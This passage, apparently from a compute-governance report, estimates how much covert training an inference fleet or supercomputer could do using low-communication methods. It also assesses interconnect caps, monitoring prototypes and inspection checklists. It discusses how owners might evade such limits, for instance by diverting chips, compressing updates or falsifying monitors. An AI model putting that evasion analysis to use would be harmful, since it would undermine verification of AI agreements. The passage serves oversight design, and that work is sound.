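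| Groups | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | Extra FLOP to close the gap at 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | none |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | about 5% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | about 25% |

The conversion uses their own fit, in which loss falls with the number of parameters to the power of 0.095. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so FLOP grow with the square of the model's size, and loss falls with FLOP to the power of about 0.048. Because that exponent is small, closing a 1% gap in loss takes roughly a quarter more computing. An assessor can therefore treat the quality loss as one more part of the penalty factor, about 1.25 for eight groups.

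The gap shrinks as models grow, but perhaps not indefinitely. With four groups, it was 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the larger model instead of tuning them, so tuning might have narrowed the gap there. Nobody has published such a comparison at hundreds of billions of parameters.

### What teams have trained this way

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes INTELLECT-1 as the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters. Volunteers and companies contributed up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes trained for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging their weight changes, so the GPUs were training about 82% of the time.

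Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. Participants could join and leave freely, and about 17 contributed to each round on average. They exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made an exchange 146 times smaller than sending every value in 32 bits. Each participant added whatever it left out to its changes for the next round.

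The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens in an ordinary cluster. LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests. The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the slow links affected performance.

Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchange, so the GPUs trained 94.5% of the time. While training, each GPU did about 530 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, calculated from the batch size. That is a utilisation of 24% of its 16-bit peak, close to Beam's 21%.

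The links in the paper were probably eight times as fast as it states. It gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. By its own compression figures, each participant's update is about 2 GB, so downloading the updates of 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The paper reports 70 seconds, which fits 500 megabytes per second much better. At the stated speed, the GPUs would have spent only about two thirds of the time training. An assessor who takes 500 megabits per second as proven sufficient would underestimate the bandwidth such a run needs.

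*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., April 2026) removed the need for groups to keep the same pace. Each group sends slices of its weights to a central program, which merges whatever arrives within a short window and sends back the result. The program leaves out groups that have failed, and they catch up when they return. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens across eight groups averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for standard training. Small mixture-of-experts models also did about as well as they did with standard training.

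This design also reduces the losses from failures, because a broken chip stops only its own group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training that continues with fewer chips after a failure. At 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, about nine times the GPU failure rate that Meta recorded for Llama 3, so the gain on real clusters is probably smaller.

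Google DeepMind also used the method between distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over such links. Its quality comparison, 64.1% against 64.4% on benchmarks, appears to come from the 5-billion-parameter test, since the averages match, so it isn't direct evidence about the larger model.

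Two further experiments are directly relevant to inference fleets. In the first, the team mixed two generations of TPU whose speeds differed by at least 18%, and the model's quality matched that of a run in which all groups waited for one another. An assessor who treats each type of chip separately, as is usual, could therefore miss capacity that the owner can combine. In the second, the team trained with four groups and added up to twelve more for part of the time, to imitate capacity that is free only at night. Training took 62% of the time it took without the extra groups, compared with 80% for standard training that used the same extra chips.

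Results from a less experienced team were much worse. In October 2026, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues reported in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* that they had joined the Dutch machine Snellius with LUMI and Frontier, up to 7,400 km apart, to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each exchange and save took about 110 seconds however long the groups had trained, so in a test with two groups on LUMI, the overhead fell from 32% of the time at 100 local steps to 5.7% at 1,000 and 3.1% at 2,000. The run also continued despite four site departures in 24 hours.

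The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training on Snellius alone. Its loss was about 6% higher, whereas Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7% for four groups and a model of similar size. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since a higher learning rate alone lowered the single-site perplexity to 24.5. The team calls cross-site training "operational rather than competitive".

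The next table compares these runs by the amount of training they did. Most of the FLOP figures were calculated using the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Training arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
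| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025, largest token budget | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026, main test | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier, 2026 | 0.6 billion | 3 | 100 | about 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Covenant-72B, the largest, used about a thousandth of the reference run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives the same ratio between earlier internet-trained models and Grok 4. Larger tests exist, but they don't close the gap. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a trial of a related method, DiLoCoX, on a 107-billion-parameter model, using 20 nodes of eight GPUs each. The loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for standard synchronisation, and the developers didn't disclose how much text they used. Clark concludes that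 the developers reduced the risk of training at this scale but didn't fully train a model.

### Each group needs the whole model

In all these methods, every group must hold a complete copy of the model in training. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the training state takes 32 TB, so each group needs at least 400 H100s. The second optimizer adds 8 bytes per parameter for its copy of the weights and its running average, which raises the total to 48 TB. Most of this extra data can stay in the servers' ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate in the 2025 paper that a 100-billion-parameter model then needs only about 2% more memory on the chips.

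Memory was tight for Covenant-72B. Its training state takes 1.15 TB, and a participant's eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory, so the software kept moving parts of the state out of the GPUs and back within each round. A participant would need about 28 times as much memory to train the 2-trillion-parameter model in the same way.

Inside a group, training continues as usual. Nodes exchange gradients at every step, and expert traffic is heavy if the experts are spread over several nodes, so the group's own network matters as much as before. A site of small nodes joined by slow links does not make a good group, even if it exchanges little data with other sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates low-communication training under proposed rules and recommends registration thresholds that cover a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

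### Two earlier estimates, revised

Suppose the owner of the thin-network fleet, with 200 racks and 25 Gb/s per GPU, divides it into eight groups of 25 racks. The racks in each group still exchange gradients at every step, which takes about 18 seconds, so the best batch remains about 41 million tokens per group and 330 million for the fleet. If the groups exchange weight changes with each other every 100 steps, this adds about 1% to the training time.

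The main gain is that large batches waste less text. According to the fits of Charles and colleagues, the best batch size for a model with 2.4 billion parameters is about 3.5 times as large with eight groups as with standard training. If the middle guess for the critical batch size rises by the same factor, from 100 million to 350 million tokens, the network penalty falls from 3.6 to 1.6. The quality loss multiplies this by 1.25, and failures, storage and untested servers multiply it by another 1.2. The combined penalty is 2.4 instead of 4.3, and the reference run takes a little over two and a half years instead of nearly five.

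This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a result on a model about 800 times smaller. If the gain disappears at large scale, the old factor of 4.3 still holds. An assessor setting a limit that has to last for years should use the lower factor, because research on these methods is moving quickly.

Slow links between centres are also a weaker barrier for scientific supercomputers than they first seemed. Five groups training a 2-trillion-parameter model, with 10-second steps and an exchange of 4-bit parameter changes every 100 steps, need only about 13 Gb/s each. The Swiss centre CSCS alone has an external connection of 400 Gb/s. If JUPITER, Frontier, Alps, LUMI and Leonardo each devoted all their GPUs to one run at 31% utilisation, they would finish the reference run in about 11 months, or 11 to 13 months after allowing for the quality loss from splitting training among four to eight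 groups. Five countries or institutions would have to give up their largest machines for about a year.

### Companies with their own fast links

Large companies already train across sites without reducing synchronisation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several frontier models came from runs that combined data centres. Google trained its first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs at several sites. Each group held one copy of the model, with ordinary synchronisation between the copies.

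Distance is a minor obstacle, since a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre. Link capacity matters more. When two sites train the 671-billion-parameter model together, each sends 1.34 TB per step, which takes 11 seconds over a 1 Tb/s link and about 1 second over a 10 Tb/s link. Microsoft says the private network between its AI data centres supports up to 400 Tb/s. An assessor should therefore ask for the capacity of every private link between an owner's sites, and count well-connected sites as one cluster.

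### Reinforcement learning on an inference fleet

In reinforcement learning, an existing model attempts thousands of tasks, such as math or programming problems. Producing these attempts is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and a trainer changes the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The updated model then tries again.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run in which independent inference workers generated the attempts with vLLM, a program that companies also use to serve models to customers, and passed them to the trainer as files. Workers could join or leave without interrupting the run, and only the trainer had to store gradients and optimizer state.

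The split between generation and training depends on whether one counts arithmetic or chip time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if every token were used once, training would account for three quarters of the arithmetic. Generation takes a larger share of chip time because memory speed limits it. Based on DeepSeek's figures, a GPU does about 137 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic when generating answers and about 340 when pretraining the same model. At those speeds, generating a token takes nearly as much chip time as training on it. Generation's share rises further because trainers discard many attempts and chips may wait while the model's programs run. OpenRLHF, an open-source program for this kind of training, spends about 80% of its time on generation, according to its developers.

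Reinforcement learning's share of the total also varies a lot between models:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Share of the two together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours against 2.66 million for its base model, V3 | about 5% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about equal computing, according to xAI's launch presentation | about half |
| Beam, 2026 | 7 million chip-hours against 3.2 million | nearly 70% |

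Three models from three developers are too few to establish a reliable trend, and Beam's share is high partly because its pretraining was small. The Beam and DeepSeek shares are measured in chip-hours and would be lower in FLOP if generation dominated. Still, if xAI's chart is right, only about half of the reference run was pretraining.

The traffic between generators and trainer is light. After each update, every rack needs the new weights, which take up 671 GB for the example model at one byte per parameter. A rack with 25 Gb/s per GPU receives them in 3 seconds. Even a remote site with a single 10 Gb/s connection would receive one copy in nine minutes, and could then pass it on to its own racks. A rack that generates 130,000 tokens per second sends back roughly a megabyte per second, even with a probability attached to each token. The trainer's own racks still have to exchange gradients,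 but only once per update, and updates are often minutes apart.

The network penalty that makes the thin-network fleet poor at pretraining therefore nearly disappears for reinforcement learning. Beam's 7 million chip-hours would take the fleet's 14,400 GPUs about 20 days, or 24 after applying the factor of 1.2 for failures, storage and untested servers. Inference chips gain even more. On a fleet of Maia 200s, generation could use Microsoft's existing inference software. The guessed twofold software slowdown would then apply only to the trainer, which the owner could run on a few racks of ordinary GPUs.

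DeepSeek's serving nodes had about 9,800 spare GPU-hours a day, enough to do all of R1's reinforcement learning in 15 days. At that rate, pretraining V3 would take about nine months. The reinforcement learning still changed the model a great deal, raising its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from V3's 39% to R1's 80%.

Reinforcement learning starts from a finished model, and the owner of an inference fleet already has the weights of every model it serves. The gains are clearest on tasks that a program can score, and nobody knows how much repeated rounds can improve one base model. An assessor should report the fleet's chip-hours for reinforcement learning separately from its pretraining capacity, because a single penalty factor would hide the difference between the two. A FLOP limit in an agreement also needs to state whether the compute used to generate text counts.

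### Small weight adjustments

An owner can also train a small addition to a model without changing the original weights. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It pairs a large table of weights with two narrow tables, which are multiplied together to give a correction with the same dimensions as the original. For a table of 7,168 × 7,168 weights and a width of 16, the two narrow tables contain about 230,000 numbers, compared with 51 million in the original.

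If the additions come to 1% of the 671 billion parameters, a high estimate for small widths, training needs 671 GB for the frozen weights and 107 GB for the state of the additions. Together that is less than a tenth of the 10.7 TB that full training takes. Gradient traffic falls a hundredfold, so at 1 Gb/s per GPU, an exchange that takes 300 seconds in full training takes 3 seconds. In reinforcement learning, the trainer also only needs to send the generators the additions, which are about 13 GB in 16-bit numbers.

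LoRA reduces the arithmetic much less. Each token still goes forward and backward through the whole model, and LoRA skips only the calculation of gradients for the frozen weights, so a token takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6. The chips also still need training software.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found in 2025 that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning and on small and medium-sized data sets. It fell behind when the data contained more information than LoRA's added parameters could store. LoRA is therefore a poor substitute for pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens, but it works well for specialising an existing model. Fine-tuning the 671-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, one GB300 rack would finish that in about six hours, or in about a day at a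 quarter of that speed.

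## What a declared purpose limits, and what makes a limit binding

An owner can run reinforcement learning and small weight adjustments on the same chips that serve users, so a cluster declared to be for inference can still do a lot of training. How much depends on the hardware and on how many chip-hours the declared work uses. Owners usually present the declaration, the hardware and the workload as one assurance, so the assessor has to judge each separately.

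### The label, the hardware and the free hours

Declaring a cluster's purpose doesn't change what its hardware can do. Reflection AI used the same racks and network to train Beam and to run its core inference, and declaring the racks for inference wouldn't have slowed the training. The declaration does give inspectors a claim to test. A fleet that really serves users has customers and a load that rises and falls over the day, and its operator has little reason to let one job hold thousands of GPUs for weeks.

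The penalty factor measures how much the hardware limits training. It came to about 1.2 for an inference fleet with a training-grade network, under 2 for the large scientific supercomputers, and between 2.4 and 4.3 for a fleet with low-bandwidth links between racks.

The free hours are the computing time left after the declared work. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, average use of its serving fleet was 18% below the peak. A company that has just bought chips for future demand may have much more time to spare.

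One formula combines the hardware and the free hours:

covert capacity = chips × diverted share × time × usable speed ÷ penalty factor

Covert capacity is the amount of training, in FLOP, that an owner could do without declaring it. The usable speed is what one chip achieves in a purpose-built training cluster, so network losses enter the formula only once, in the penalty factor. Suppose a state declares 200,000 GPUs for inference, diverts 20% of them, and gets 1 PFLOP/s of useful arithmetic from each. The table shows how long those 40,000 GPUs need for the reference run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

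| Penalty factor | Comparable case | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose-built training cluster | 145 days |
| 1.3 | Inference fleet with a training-grade network | 188 days |
| 3 | Thin links between racks, or inference chips with new training software | 434 days |
| 100 | Strict cap on the links between pods | 40 years |

A penalty of 1.3 delays the owner by six weeks. An owner can make up for even a penalty of 3 by diverting more chips. If all 200,000 GPUs stopped serving users, they would finish the run in 87 days at that penalty, though users would notice the outage.

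The assessor can also turn the formula round and ask how large the penalty must be to keep a fleet below an agreed limit:

penalty needed = chips × diverted share × time × usable speed ÷ agreed limit

For the same 200,000 GPUs over one year, this gives:

| Share diverted | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP | Limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 3.2 | none needed |
| 20% | 126 | 13 | 2.5 |
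| 100% | 631 | 63 | 13 |

Ordinary differences between networks produce penalties of 1.2 to 4.3, which are enough only where the limit is high and the owner can divert few chips. The required penalty doubles whenever the number of chips, their speed or the length of the agreement doubles, so a fleet that is safely below the limit this year may exceed it in two years.

Inspectors can instead limit the diverted share through compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the owner's register of chip use by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. With a penalty of 1.2, the register would have to account for more than 90% of the example fleet's chip-hours under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.8% under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Accounting for 99.8% of a working fleet's hours seems infeasible, particularly since Scher and Thiergart say the trusted data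 centre would be difficult to set up. They also expect that a capable state could disguise its power use. A large physical penalty would make the accounting much easier. At a penalty of 100, the owner could leave 16% of the hours unexplained even under the lower limit.

### Capping the links between pods

The best-developed proposal for such a penalty is an interconnect limit, which caps the data rate between groups of chips, called pods, so that inference works but large-scale training is very slow. Kulp and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the maker assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one in advance to connect only to the others in that pod. Traffic to the outside goes through a low-bandwidth link, and the chips need to stop working if they detect tampering.

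Broken parts are a problem for this design. If each GPU fails on average once every 79,000 hours, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 14,400 GPUs has a failure every five and a half hours. Not every failure requires a new chip, but technicians would often have to replace chips in a set that is supposed to stay fixed. The same paper describes an alternative called an adjustable cap, in which every chip has a secure cryptographic identity and can check which other chips are connected to it. That should make replacements easier.

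Both versions need chips with new features. Scher and Thiergart adapt the idea to existing chips by putting the limit in the network equipment. A physical switch would set each pod's outside connection to either about 1 Mb/s or a normal 400 Gb/s. Inspectors would check the switch's position with cameras and unannounced visits, without needing to see the owner's code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible in under two years. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that most policy proposals rely on them without much engineering analysis.

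Scher and Thiergart derive their cap from Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. Such a pod can process about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and the pod receives 85 KB per second. Standard training needs 131 GB per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

They then assume that low-communication training would let an owner exchange updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller, which would reduce the traffic to 13.1 MB per second. A cap of 125 KB per second (1 Mb/s) would still slow that run about a hundredfold and leave room for the 85 KB of tokens. They call the numbers illustrative, partly because the evidence for such strong compression came from fine-tuning a finished model.

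Splitting the model into a pipeline across pods doesn't get around the cap. In their example, 128 pods each hold a few layers and pass on a list of 5,000 numbers for every token. At 125 KB per second, the pipeline can process only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the lists a hundredfold raises this to 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the 671-billion-parameter model, with one complete copy in each 72-GPU rack. It assumes 10 seconds of computing per step, full overlap, and a central server that merges the updates, so each rack sends and receives 1.34 TB per uncompressed exchange.

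| Cap per rack, each way | Standard training | Exchange every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | Exchange every 100 steps, 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | 1.1 million | 2,700 | 107 |
| 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 134,000 | 340 | 13 |
| 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) | 1,100 | 2.7 | 1 |

The exact cap matters a great deal, because at 1 Gb/s, the speed of an ordinary office network, a rack could train almost normally with published methods. The last column combines gains that nobody has shown together at this scale, and it leaves out the quality lost when hundreds of racks train separately. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 groups to 64 wasted most of the added work. The true penalties are therefore probably higher than the column shows. An assessor setting a cap for several years should still use the last column, because the methods keep improving.

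The cap also has to cover every link, because removing the back-end network without capping the remaining links would do little to limit training. If each of a rack's 18 servers keeps a 200 Gb/s connection for user requests, each GPU still has 50 Gb/s. For the thin-network fleet, the middle estimates of the network penalty were 1.5 at 100 Gb/s and 3.6 at 25 Gb/s, so the penalty at 50 Gb/s would fall between those values.

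A model that doesn't fit into one pod faces a much higher penalty, because the parts of a single copy have to exchange data under the bandwidth cap. Two GB300 racks can hold the 2-trillion-parameter model and, without the cap, could process about 185,000 tokens per second. If the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, a cap of 1 MB per second lets about 30 tokens per second pass between the racks, a penalty of about 6,000. Even with hundredfold compression, the penalty would be 60, compared with 13 for a model that fits in one pod.

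Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* claims that its cap of 1 Gb/s per rack would make training a model with 60 trillion parameters at least 350 times as expensive. This estimate comes from an AI-generated appendix. The paper makes no such claim for models that fit in one pod, for which the table gives a penalty of about 3x or less with low-communication methods. The design comes from a vendor, and nobody has yet built it or tested it against an adversary.

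### A prototype on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of the mechanism on real hardware. They used two nodes with two A100 GPUs each, and monitoring software recorded how much data crossed the link between the nodes. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't independent of the 2024 proposal.

The training workloads were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a small mixture-of-experts model, both spread over the two nodes. For inference, they served a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. The averages differed greatly:

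| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Text inference | about 10 kB per second, with short spikes |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 kB per second |
| Video generation | less than images, because each clip takes longer to produce |

They propose a hard cap of 1 MB per second, or an alert when traffic exceeds that rate. Since their monitor could miss short bursts, they also set an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour.

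During training, the software sharded the weights across both nodes, which moves about 1.5 times as much data as synchronising gradients alone. This widened the gap slightly, but it hardly matters because the gap is more than 100,000-fold.

They also tested DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, and the monitor flagged them.

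An alert doesn't show how much a hard cap would slow this run, but the published figures allow an estimate. The standard run moved 10 TB at 2 GB per second, so it lasted roughly 80 minutes. Sending 100 GB under a cap of 1 MB per second would take 28 hours, about 20 times as long. If the updates were in 16-bit numbers and the owner compressed them as strongly as Covenant-72B did, the exchanges would take only 23 minutes and could run in the background. A cap of 1 MB per second therefore can't be relied on to stop training of a model this small. It can only protect against training of much larger models, which the prototype didn't test.

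Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses. The monitor runs on the owner's machines, and they call it trivially easy to falsify. It records only the main Ethernet port and the traffic between chips inside a node, so it would miss traffic on other network cards. They didn't test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they say the mechanism may not work against such methods. They also tested no scientific workloads.

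Even a cluster used only for its declared purpose would have to exceed the cap to load a model quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second. They suggest allowing rare bursts above the cap, or having a server that the inspectors trust check the weights before passing them to the pod.

The cap would also have to be higher on a production cluster. Their estimate of 1.4 MB per second for a 72-GPU node serving DeepSeek-R1 exceeds both 1 MB per second and their proposed default of 1 to 10 Mb/s. An image service that sent 700 kB per second continuously would move 2.5 GB in an hour and set off the volume alert. The inspectors would therefore have to set the cap for each kind of pod, preferably with separate values for incoming and outgoing data.

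### How long the gap will last

The case for relying on interconnect limits is that training moves far more data than inference. Inference sends tokens, which take up two or three bytes each, while training sends gradients, which take up a terabyte for a large model and grow with model size. Scher and Thiergart estimate that even if the owner cut training traffic 10,000-fold, training would still need to move about 150 times as much data as inference. Compressing the tokens could widen this gap, since a token in ordinary text probably carries less than one bit of new information. Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to close it.

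By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that capping bandwidth may soon stop delaying frontier training and that its long-term value is increasingly doubtful, because Google DeepMind's low-communication methods need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A hundredfold reduction is too small to support that conclusion for every cap. It would defeat a cap of 1 Gb/s once an owner added modest compression, but at 1 Mb/s the penalty would still be in the thousands.

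The more worrying comparison is with the 10,000-fold reduction in data that Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024. By exchanging compressed changes every 30 steps, each participant in Covenant-72B has since sent roughly 2,200 times less data than under standard training, which is within a factor of five of that assumption. However, each participant also downloaded all the others' updates, and the data it received fell only a little more than a hundredfold. A cap on incoming traffic is therefore currently the stronger barrier, unless an owner finds a way to merge updates outside the pods without making the result much larger.

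Commercial inference could weaken a cap even if training methods stopped improving. DeepSeek's expert traffic is far too heavy for a capped link, and moving the stored context of a 5,000-token conversation from prefill to decode over such a link would take six minutes. The pod would therefore have to include both the prefill and decode GPUs, 176 in DeepSeek's case. Larger pods, such as those of Google's inference TPU, are already on sale, and GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* reports that a company has announced an inference design meant to scale to thousands of GPUs.

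A cap does not limit training inside the pod. The table shows how long training would take on one pod if every chip did 1 PFLOP/s of useful arithmetic.

| Chips in the pod | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.4 years | 220 years |
| 1,152 | 100 days | 14 years |
| 9,600 | 12 days | 1.7 years |

If an agreement sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, a cap around pods of 1,152 chips is almost useless. An agreement that relies on caps therefore needs to limit pod size too, and serving companies will want it to allow larger pods over time.

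US export controls show how a badly chosen limit can fail. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 rules used the speed of a chip's links as one criterion, which the US government dropped in 2023 because it was too easy to game. DeepSeek trained V3 on NVIDIA's H800, which had slower links than the H100. This shows how little a modest reduction achieves when engineers can adapt their software. It is weak evidence about a cap of 1 Mb/s around a whole pod, because the H800's links were still thousands of times faster than the caps discussed here.

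Reinforcement learning is harder to stop, because the text that a fleet generates for it is the same kind of traffic that a cap has to let out. The new weights coming in are easier to limit. At 1 MB per second, a full copy of the 671-billion-parameter model takes about eight days to arrive, but LoRA additions of 13 GB take less than four hours. Inspectors could reduce this risk by regularly erasing a pod's memory and reloading it from an approved copy of the weights. A rack can take in 86 GB a day at that rate, so daily erasure would stop an owner from building up a complete new model but not a set of small additions. To catch small additions, inspectors would have to record the tokens going in and out and re-run a sample on another cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this approach more involved, since it normally requires access to the content of the traffic, while a cap requires only the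 amount.

On this evidence, a cap near 1 Mb/s around pods of about a hundred chips is strong enough to rely on against pretraining of large models for the next few years, provided that the parties review the number every year. It isn't strong enough on its own against reinforcement learning. An agreement might also need to last longer. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and Thiergart point out that an owner can quickly reverse limits in network equipment, as a state might after leaving a treaty, so an agreement meant to last a decade or more would need a more permanent limit.

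Interconnect limits don't suit scientific supercomputers. A simulation that gives each GPU a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells has to send a million numbers across each face of the block at every time step. In double precision, that is 8 MB per face for a single variable. Sending it at 1 MB per second would take eight seconds, while the whole step should take a fraction of a second. For these machines, the assessor has to rely on job records that prove the declared work uses up the computing time.

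### What a cap costs honest operators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the software version would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new equipment. A version that could withstand a determined state would need special network devices, inspectors, cameras and perhaps metal enclosures around the pods to block hidden radio links.

Loading models is a bigger problem for operators. At 125 KB per second, a pod would need 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed for a short period, for instance once every 48 hours. An operator who finds a fault in a new model might then have to wait up to two days to replace it on every pod. The fast period also needs supervision, because pods could exchange weight changes during it. With 10-second training steps, they would exchange once every 17,000 steps, far more than the roughly 2,000 steps between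 exchanges in published tests. Training this way would probably work poorly, but inspectors could rule it out by letting in only approved weights.

A cap would restrict image services most. The prototype's images were about 1.4 MB each, so a cap of 1 MB per second allows about 43 a minute, however many GPUs the pod has. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and watching the few image pods more closely.

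Operators would also have to reorganise how they serve text. Pods couldn't share stored conversation contexts, so a user's next message would have to go back to the same pod, or a new pod would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid Computing would send every request to a random pod, which would make this reprocessing normal but make it harder for pods to pass training data to one another. It also wants pods to do only inference, so web searches, code run by models, debugging and fine-tuning would move to other machines. Lucid admits that this is the hardest requirement for developers, and that random routing could slow the service when demand is high.

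Under a strict cap, the owner also can't use idle chips for most training. DeepSeek, for example, could use the serving nodes it frees at night only for jobs that fit inside one pod.

Some operators might accept some of the drawbacks anyway, because a bandwidth cap also makes model weights harder to steal. Copying out a 671 GB model at 1 MB per second would take about eight days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing data as a security measure for some models.

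### What an inspector should record

The inspector's record should let another assessor repeat the calculation without visiting the site.

| Item | What to record | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Pod size | Number of accelerators on one set of fast links, including cables to neighbouring racks | How much training can avoid the cap |
| Uplinks | Every connection that leaves the pod, including storage, management and wireless devices, with a measured data rate | The penalty factor |
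| Switches | Model, free ports, links between layers, the position of any limiter, and spare switches in storage | How fast the network could become after a change |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, the servers' ordinary memory and disks, per pod | The largest model that one pod can train |
| Longest jobs | Number of chips, duration and declared purpose, plus all chip-hours without an explanation | The diverted share |

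The record should include ordinary memory because training state can be offloaded to it. Counting the servers' own memory, a GB200 rack has 30.5 TB of fast memory by Lucid's figures, nearly enough for the training state of the 2-trillion-parameter model. Disks are slower but can add much more capacity, so Lucid recommends that owners declare them and accept a cap on their size.

To check the uplinks, the inspector should run the all-reduce test between pods, in both directions, and open a sample of servers to look for undeclared network cards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also suggests cameras, tamper-resistant enclosures and logs of which chips communicate, so that the owner can't rebuild the network after the inspectors leave. If the storeroom holds enough unused 400 Gb/s switches and cables for the whole site, the assessor should calculate a second penalty factor for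 the rebuilt network and estimate how many days rebuilding would take.

The last input to the calculation comes from the job records. If a year's logs leave 10 million GPU-hours unexplained, and each GPU runs at 1 PFLOP/s, the owner could have done 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training on a cluster with no penalty. A measured penalty of 1.2 reduces the total to 3 × 10²⁵, which is still three times the European Union's threshold, and the inspectors should ask what the chips were doing. A penalty of 100 reduces it to 3.6 × 10²³, less computing than went into Covenant-72B.
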